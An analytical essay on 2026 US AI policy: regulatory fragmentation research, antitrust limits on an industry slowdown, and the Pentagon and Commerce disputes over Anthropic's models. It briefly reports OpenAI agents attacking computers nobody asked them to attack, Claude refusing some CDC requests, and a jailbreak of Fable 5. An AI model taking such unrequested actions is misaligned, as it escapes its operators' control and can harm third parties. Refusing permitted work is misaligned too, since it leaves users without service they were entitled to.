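The increase in overhead is about 1% of a company's assets, which is a lot for many firms. Companies also hired more people, presumably to deal with the agencies. Fragmentation seems to have kept out competitors too. The same rise in fragmentation was associated with 0.67 fewer new listings among a company's close rivals and about six fewer rivals in total. In the published version, Kalmenovitz and colleagues also report that small firms became more likely to leave the industry.

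These estimates are less secure than those for the banks, because no law assigned companies to more or fewer agencies on a fixed schedule. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in fragmentation that could serve as an experiment but found no suitable ones. Moving into a difficult market might bring a company both new regulators and higher costs, although the results held up when the researchers dropped companies that had changed industry or size sharply.

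The index also counts agencies without measuring whether they disagree. Freedom of information presumably scores so high because nearly every agency handles requests for its own records, which needn't involve conflict. A topic could score low even if two agencies issued contradictory orders on it.

### Duplication or inconsistency?

To separate duplication from inconsistency, Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at topics on which agencies mostly publish jointly. Agencies that write a document together are unlikely to contradict each other in it, so any cost should come mainly from duplication. For companies that dealt mostly with such topics, the estimated effect of fragmentation on overhead was 0.432, compared with 0.545 for other companies. Nearly all the other outcomes changed in the same direction.

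In the published version, they conclude that the burden comes from redundancy and "more prominently" from inconsistency. The overhead figures alone give this claim only modest support, since about four fifths of the effect remains when agencies write rules together. Agencies can still enforce a joint rule differently, as the bank examiners did, so joint publication may not remove every inconsistency. But the figures suggest that coordinating the text of rules would eliminate only part of the cost.

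The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conflicting aims. Agencies may publish separately because they have opposed mandates and disagree, or because they have never thought of cooperating.

### Who gained from overlap

Companies spent less on lobbying when their regulation became more fragmented. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that the companies were less sure where to direct their efforts, and that firms with fewer regulators can capture them more easily. This is weak support for the theory that splitting authority guards against capture. Protection against capture may benefit the public, but a study of company accounts would record it only as a cost to firms. Kalmenovitz and colleagues say their results don't settle whether federal regulation is effective.

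Fragmentation may also filter out weak deals. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, the finance researchers Hasan, Gu, Li and Hu report that a one-standard-deviation rise in fragmentation made a company about 21.7% less likely to become a takeover target. Among the takeovers that happened, share prices reacted better when the target's regulation was more fragmented, and the researchers argue that only buyers with a strong reason persist. But this doesn't show that the deterred deals were bad. After the 2016 election, when the fragmentation index fell sharply, companies with highly fragmented regulation became more likely targets than others. That supports the deterrent effect, although the new administration also changed much else that buyers care about.

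Some overlap may benefit regulators' own staff. A summary of the published *Regulatory Fragmentation* reports that officials are more likely to be promoted when their agency moves into topics outside its core expertise. AI is an attractive topic of this kind, so agencies may take an interest in it whether or not they contribute anything useful.

### What carries over to AI

The bank study suggests that a common safety standard wouldn't be enough to make AI regulators act consistently. If a state office and a federal office enforced the same standard, the state office might go easier on a developer that employed many local people, especially in a downturn. Its staff might also know less about the technology. Taking turns to examine a developer would save both sides money, but the laxer office would then weaken the stricter one's enforcement. Agarwal and colleagues recommend triggers that let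 a more distant regulator step in during bad times and at larger banks. An AI law could use similar triggers, such as a serious incident or a model above a certain capability.

The size of these effects doesn't carry over to AI regulation. The rotation worked as an experiment because thousands of fairly similar banks were rated on one scale, and enough of them failed for researchers to compare failure rates. There are only a few frontier AI developers, they have no common rating, and the worst accidents that safety offices worry about would be too rare to compare in this way.

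The fragmentation index would also miss much of AI regulation, because it leaves out presidential documents, state laws, foreign regulators, confidential export-control letters and phone calls. It covers listed companies, so it is of little use for measuring the cost to start-ups, even though the findings on entry suggest that small firms may suffer most. If so, several offices that each add a reasonable safety requirement could together weaken the competition that another authority is trying to protect.

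AI developers are also unlikely to gain from rivalry between regulators. The permit models predict a gain when either regulator's approval is enough, but AI developers usually have to satisfy every authority. In *Regulatory Regimes*, Albrecht, Bronfman and Messenheimer (1996) derived a similar gain for the American regulators of securities and futures, but only where the products they oversee are substitutes.

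Neither study measures what happens when authorities openly pursue opposite aims. The bank examiners shared a rulebook and a formal duty to keep banks safe, but still differed by about a tenth of a notch. Authorities with different duties may well differ by more, but we can't tell from these data by how much, or which of them would be right.

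## Competition law against an agreed slowdown of AI development

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several American AI companies said that AI was advancing too fast and that they should slow down together. Competition (antitrust) law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce that law, and state governments and private customers can also sue under it. The public aims of slowing AI and protecting competition therefore conflicted, but no American authority had a general power to order a slowdown.

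### The request and the replies

The companies had been moving towards this position for months. In June, an institute within Anthropic wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed legislation to slow AI development after two of the company's AI agents went rogue (Semafor, *Altman says he supports AI regulation*, 2026). On 9 September, OpenAI's policy chief called for mandatory national safety rules (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

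Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further a few days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei conceded that some of the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*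 (Constantin, 2026), Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety talks, which governments would not have to join.

Altman publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models. On 14 September Altman added that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to significantly raise capability. On 15 September Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

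Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on the same day Lehane spoke that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would add to the danger. He gave this as a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic directly and noted that the president sets AI policy. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the leading companies from challengers. Law360 describes the exemption as broad, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

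### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first prove an agreement, so a company that slows down on its own doesn't break this rule.

If there is an agreement, judges apply one of two tests. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, which means judges condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between direct competitors to limit output usually fall into the second group.

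If two developers agreed to share a test that detects whether a model can help build a biological weapon, a court would probably ask whether the sharing raises prices or delays products, and whether it helps both companies make better products. If they instead agreed not to train larger models before next summer, a court could rule against them without considering any evidence about weapons.

The Supreme Court has occasionally applied the rule of reason to limits on output. It did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about limits on televised college football, because teams need some common rules to have a sport at all. The NCAA, the college sports association that had set the limits, still lost. AI companies would find it hard to argue that they need common rules in the same way, because each can make a model without its rivals' help.

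A pause might not be lawful under the rule of reason either. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called that defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition gives better results, so judges could not accept the argument that it was too dangerous in one industry. An AI company that defended a pause by pointing to the dangers of racing would be making much the same argument.

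Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. But a bridge collapse can also kill people who had no part in the engineer's contract, so the scale of the possible disaster is probably a better reason to treat AI differently. No company can be sure that a judge would accept that reason.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the slowdown. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In the scheme, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

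| How companies slow down | Risk under Section 1 | Weakness as a safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Medium, because one company's failed test still stops another's work | Works only if every leading developer signs |
| The companies promise one another to pause | High, because a court may find it illegal per se | Companies have a strong motive to cheat |
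| A statute requires them to pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more effective, but they are also the best evidence that the companies have made an unlawful agreement. Amodei and Lehane may therefore both be right about the waiver. Without one, companies can probably share test methods and incident reports, but they would seriously risk breaking competition law by agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI.

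### A lawsuit built on public statements

On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which could have harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). The plaintiffs want an injunction and damages of three times the customers' loss.

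Without leaked emails or confidential witnesses, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They cite Amodei's call for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. This is probably wise, because a sincere worry about safety is a poor defence after *Professional Engineers*, and they would gain little by disputing it.

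The subscribers' weakest point is proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to set out facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Publicly praising a rival's proposal is not obviously a promise. The joint work that Lehane described may turn out to be shared testing, which would be much easier to defend than a limit on the speed of development. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, and it is hard to value the loss from getting a model a few months late.

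The plaintiffs also point out that no waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies to slow down. An official order would have been a good defence. The voluntary accord on AI that companies signed at the White House on 29 September would be a weaker one, because companies have no legal duty to keep it.

### What the agencies can promise

The FTC and the Justice Department can only partly reduce the uncertainty without a new law. From 2000 they had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for projects that were unlikely to harm competition. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), they withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they thought these relied on outdated policy statements and had fallen behind the law. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner,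 voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of an exemption doesn't mean he opposes guidance.

In 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. The research organisation RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, were among those who urged the agencies to cover AI safety in the guidelines, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

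A company can also ask about a particular plan. The Justice Department gives its view of the proposed conduct in a business review letter, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. These often take months, so they suit a standing arrangement, such as a common auditor, better than an emergency in which one company's researchers find a dangerous flaw and want to warn a rival the next day.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also protects some joint research. It guarantees that courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, however, so it might cover a shared test but not a pause in development.

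Companies have cooperated cautiously under these rules. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead thinks this may reflect fear of antitrust scrutiny. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Companies that want an exemption have a reason to emphasize legal risk, and the evidence doesn't clearly separate its effect from that of commercial pressure and rivalry.

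### Exemption, guidance or neither

The best argument for an exemption is that guidance binds only the agencies that issue it. State governments and private plaintiffs such as the *Buist* subscribers can sue even if the FTC has no objection. In April 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of software tasks that AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would increase 32-fold during a 20-month delay.

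Just Security also gives examples in which the government would benefit from an agreement. Several developers might be willing to give officials 90 days with a new model before release instead of the 30 that the voluntary framework allows, but none wants to be the only one to wait. A developer might also limit the early release of a powerful model to trusted partners to slow distillation by Chinese companies, but this works badly if a rival sells a similar model to anyone.

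Two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced a bill on 23 July that would protect such agreements, including coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. The bill covers six kinds of risk, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of human control. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop it. The article was written by people who work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

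The requirement that safety be the exclusive purpose would be difficult to apply, because a slowdown nearly always helps some participant commercially, for instance by protecting the company in the lead. If judges read "exclusive" strictly, companies would remain almost as unsure as they are now, but a loose reading could protect ordinary collusion. An American exemption would also leave European law unchanged. Constantin reports that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and has since given informal protection to standards agreed between competitors only when they concern sustainability. A joint slowdown can therefore proceed only if everyone who could challenge it chooses not to, much as a developer in the permit models needs every office's approval.

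Most of the antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, oppose an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One contributor recalls a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another says that agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance when technology changes, whereas a statute might fix a bad rule in place. But guidance that can easily be withdrawn is less useful to a company planning a pause that may outlast an administration, as the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines suggests.

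The same contributor warns that guidance should not tell officials to weigh lost competition against added safety, because *Professional Engineers* may forbid this and antitrust agencies lack the expertise. Guidance can therefore reassure companies about cooperation that does little harm to competition, such as joint testing, but it can't make a real slowdown lawful, because a slowdown has to reduce output to work.

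Critics who want neither an exemption nor guidance mostly distrust the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A pause would benefit the company in the lead. Karpf concludes that the industry should not set its own speed. One of the Chamber's contributors likewise prefers regulating AI in advance to any special treatment under antitrust law.

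Felstead's position is stronger than Ferguson's because it offers another way to slow down. Felstead notes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop at set capability thresholds. Ferguson opposes both the exemption and the companies' requests for regulation, which leaves only voluntary action by each company. But relying on legislation works only if Congress acts in time, so Felstead favours a narrow mechanism for safety agreements, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, and rejects a general exemption.

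### A game with a missing player

An invented game shows why companies might want an agreement and why the law deters them from making one. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or slow down. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 4, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. An unenforced agreement to slow down wouldn't last, because either developer could get 8 by racing while the other kept to it.

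Suppose a slowdown would gain each developer 2 units of money but cost its subscribers 3, and each developer sees a 25% chance of losing a lawsuit over it. Treble damages would be 9, so the expected cost is 2.25, which exceeds the gain, and the developer won't agree. If the law limited damages to the actual loss, the expected cost would be 0.75 and the agreement would be worthwhile. A promise by the FTC not to sue would not protect developers from lawsuits by subscribers.

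The public's interest in the slowdown depends on whether the danger is real. In a hypothetical example that ignores the developers' profits, the slowdown prevents harm worth 10 if the danger is real but only 1 if the developers are exaggerating it to avoid competition.

| | Real danger | Exaggerated danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to subscribers | 6 | 6 |
| Harm prevented | 10 | 1 |
| Net result for the public | +4 | −5 |
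| Decision of an authority that counts only competition | Block | Block |
| Decision of an authority that counts only safety | Order | Order |
| Joint decision | Allow | Block |

The competition authority blocks both slowdowns. It is right to block the second, but blocking the first leaves the public worse off by 4. In the earlier game, the safety authority and the trade authority each had a tool, and they pushed each other to extremes. Here only the competition authority can act, so the outcome is its ideal point and there is no visible fight between agencies. CAISI tests models but can't order a pause. The Commerce Department did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but it used export controls, and against only one company.

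Adding a safety authority with the power to order pauses would not be enough if safety were its only objective. It would order both slowdowns, and the competition authority couldn't undo the orders, because a company that obeys a legal order isn't conspiring. The safety authority's mandate would therefore have to include the harm to users from a slowdown.

An exemption does better than a ban only if enough of the slowdowns are justified. Suppose a justified slowdown gains the public 4 units and an unjustified one loses it 5. If the share of justified ones is p, a blanket exemption gains the public 4p − 5(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 5/9, or about 56%. If a competent official reviews each plan and approves 90% of the justified slowdowns and 20% of the others, the average gain is 3.6p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 22%. Someone who has little trust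 in the companies can therefore consistently oppose a blanket exemption and support one with a review. The bill of July 2026 is closer to a review than to a blanket exemption, but it relies on the Justice Department to go to court after receiving notice. The department would need advice from people who can judge whether a model is dangerous, and CAISI is an obvious place to find them.

### The FTC's other investigation

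The FTC also protects consumers, and in that role it is investigating whether the same companies have been too careless. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation began that summer, and the FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). It is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which could cover conduct such as advertising safeguards that a company doesn't have. Anthropic said the investigation could bring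 significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The two roles are compatible in principle, since the FTC can expect companies both to compete and to be honest about safety. But a company that wants to slow down to avoid a safety incident may lose customers if it does so alone, and may face an antitrust suit if it does so with its rivals. Having both roles in one agency doesn't solve this, because the FTC's antitrust lawyers still can't count the safety gains that its consumer protection lawyers care about. Merging a safety office with a competition office would have the same limitation unless Congress also changed the legal test.

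The consumer protection role could still help by penalizing racing. Suppose that racing brings an expected penalty of 2.5 in the game above. If the other developer slows down, racing gives 5.5, less than the 6 from slowing down as well. If the other developer races, racing gives 1.5, more than the 1 from slowing down alone. The game then has two Nash equilibria, one in which both slow down and one in which both race. The developers no longer need a binding agreement if each is confident that the other will slow down. Public statements and independent evaluators could provide that confidence, which is the best argument for OpenAI's view that it needs no waiver. With a penalty above 3, each developer would slow down whatever the other did.

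The FTC probably can't impose penalties that large. It generally collects civil penalties only after a company breaks an existing order, and an order binds only the company it names. But the FTC could put similar safety terms into separate orders against several companies. The companies would then follow similar rules without having agreed to them with one another.

### Slowing down alone

Anthropic has so far acted alone, which carries the least antitrust risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the start of pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

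A single company's delay may do little for safety if its rivals carry on. Anthropic's institute had warned in June that a lone pause would mainly change which company was in front. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay could have a larger effect if other companies copied it, but a plaintiff might then cite the similar delays as evidence of an agreement.

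Amodei's November essay also outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and limit how fast companies may advance. If Congress passed such limits, companies could slow down together by obeying the law and would need a much narrower antitrust exemption. Bills to create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models were pending in Congress in early December, but none had become law.

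## Contradictory US decisions on Anthropic's models in 2026

Before Anthropic slowed its own development, it spent much of 2026 in conflict with the US government over who could use its models and for what. The Defense Department excluded Anthropic as a security risk while the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, used its most powerful model. The Commerce Department promoted exports of American AI but also cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

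| 2026 | Against Anthropic | In its favour |
|---|---|---|
| March | The Pentagon designates it a supply-chain risk | A senior Pentagon official writes that a new contract is close |
| April | The Pentagon orders its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days | The NSA starts using the Mythos model |
| June | The Commerce Department blocks foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | It lifts the block 18 days later |
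| July and August | An Air Force laboratory tells contractors to remove Anthropic's products | The Air Force suspends the instruction, and a court in California rules for Anthropic |
| September | An appeals court upholds one of the Pentagon's two designations | The Commerce Secretary calls Anthropic and the government "in tune" |

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without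 a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet handle autonomous weapons reliably and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

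On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act instead and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

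Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This exceeded the Pentagon's powers under the supply-chain law, which don't cover contractors' other business. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Formal letters followed in early March. No American company had received the supply-chain designation before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

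Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the official reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operations, and that it had dealt with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Thayer (2026) makes a stronger case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates real uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over some lawful uses of a model the military depends on.

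The evidence in court undercut the fear of sabotage during an operation. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The Pentagon's staff and cloud providers test each new model before anyone relies on it. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

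The government then argued instead that Anthropic could build its own moral judgments into a future model before delivery. This argument is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic does train Claude to follow principles the company chose. But every AI developer shapes its models in training, so the argument depends on whether the Pentagon had a particular reason to distrust Anthropic.

### Two courts and two definitions

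The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, section 3252 of the defence code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may review decisions under the 2018 act, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on the same day in March. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one.

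Part of the difference lies in the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system, while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" it. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concluded that Anthropic met the 2018 Act's definition because it encodes restrictions that keep Claude from doing certain tasks. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive.

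Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the Act at deceptive people. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that it didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On the majority's reading, a company that openly sells mapping software with some regions switched off might also be a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, has an obvious interest in a narrow definition, but its concern that ordinary licence terms could now lead to exclusion follows fairly directly from the majority's logic.

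The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, which the wording of the statutes can't explain. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

Two incidents mattered to this question. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin gave this little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic quickly fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. The appeals judges thought the resulting dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic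 did not object to that use.

The appeals judges were also more willing to defer to the military. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

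Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals decision, so one designation is void and the other stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

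### A ban with exceptions

The NSA kept using Anthropic's models despite the ban. In April, Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, so that they could fix their systems before attackers struck. The NSA was among the agencies that began using it. In June, about six Anthropic engineers were working on the NSA's premises, according to an anonymously sourced report summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026).

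Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The agency was also testing whether the model could break into protected foreign networks. A former senior official told the newspaper that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". These reasons are plausible but hard to reconcile with the designation, which requires the Pentagon to find that no less drastic measure is reasonably available.

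Contractors got less leeway at first. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 2 April, a week after Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, the officer reissued the memo with a deadline of 29 September and no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), which the defence manufacturer sent out in April, still used nearly the same phrase, so its suppliers were working from the harsher description.

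The instruction reached many contractors late. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May, and on 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to list every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. This was difficult because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought relies on Claude. Within about a month, the Air Force told contractors they could disregard the instruction for now.

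On 2 September Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Bloomberg that Anthropic and the administration were "in tune together". But the next day Michael posted that the company "is still a designated supply chain risk". Legal experts quoted in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) thought Michael probably meant the designation still before the appeals court. If so, both statements could be true, because the Commerce Department can be on good terms with a company that the Pentagon excludes. Even so, a customer deciding whether to use Claude couldn't easily tell how much risk remained. Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned that other companies might avoid it for fear of becoming the next target.

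### The order of 12 June

Early in June Anthropic released two more capable models, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards against misuse, for the public. On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national, wherever they were, could use either model.

The immediate trigger was a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. A researcher at Amazon had found one in Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials also feared unauthorised access from China. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic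 to pause the release, without success. The models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger of the jailbreak. It argued that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It said the flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. TechSpot reported that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, reviewed the research and agreed. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release new models.

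These replies are persuasive about the jailbreak but less so about the wider concern. An answer that helps a defender find and fix a flaw can also show an attacker where it is. The government also had some reason to worry about its own systems. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that an American official later said Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised exercise to test internal networks. Even so, an agency that had just tested its networks might want time to repair them.

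Anthropic supports letting officials block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but thought this order met none of those conditions.

### How a ban on foreigners cut off Americans

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. Commerce has regularly sent these letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers, often in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

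Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. One rule cited in the letter concerns users linked to military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the order went far beyond that list, and that Lutnick didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

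Americans lost access because of the deemed export doctrine, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco who isn't a lawful permanent resident therefore needs a licence, just as one in Toronto does. Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, and it had no record of its users' nationality. Its foreign employees also lost the right to use the models.

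Suppose a model has 200 million users, 50 million of them foreign nationals. A screening system that identifies 99% of the foreign nationals would still let 500,000 through, and each of them might count as an illegal export. Few companies would take that risk when the penalties are large and they receive the letter late on a Friday. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night.

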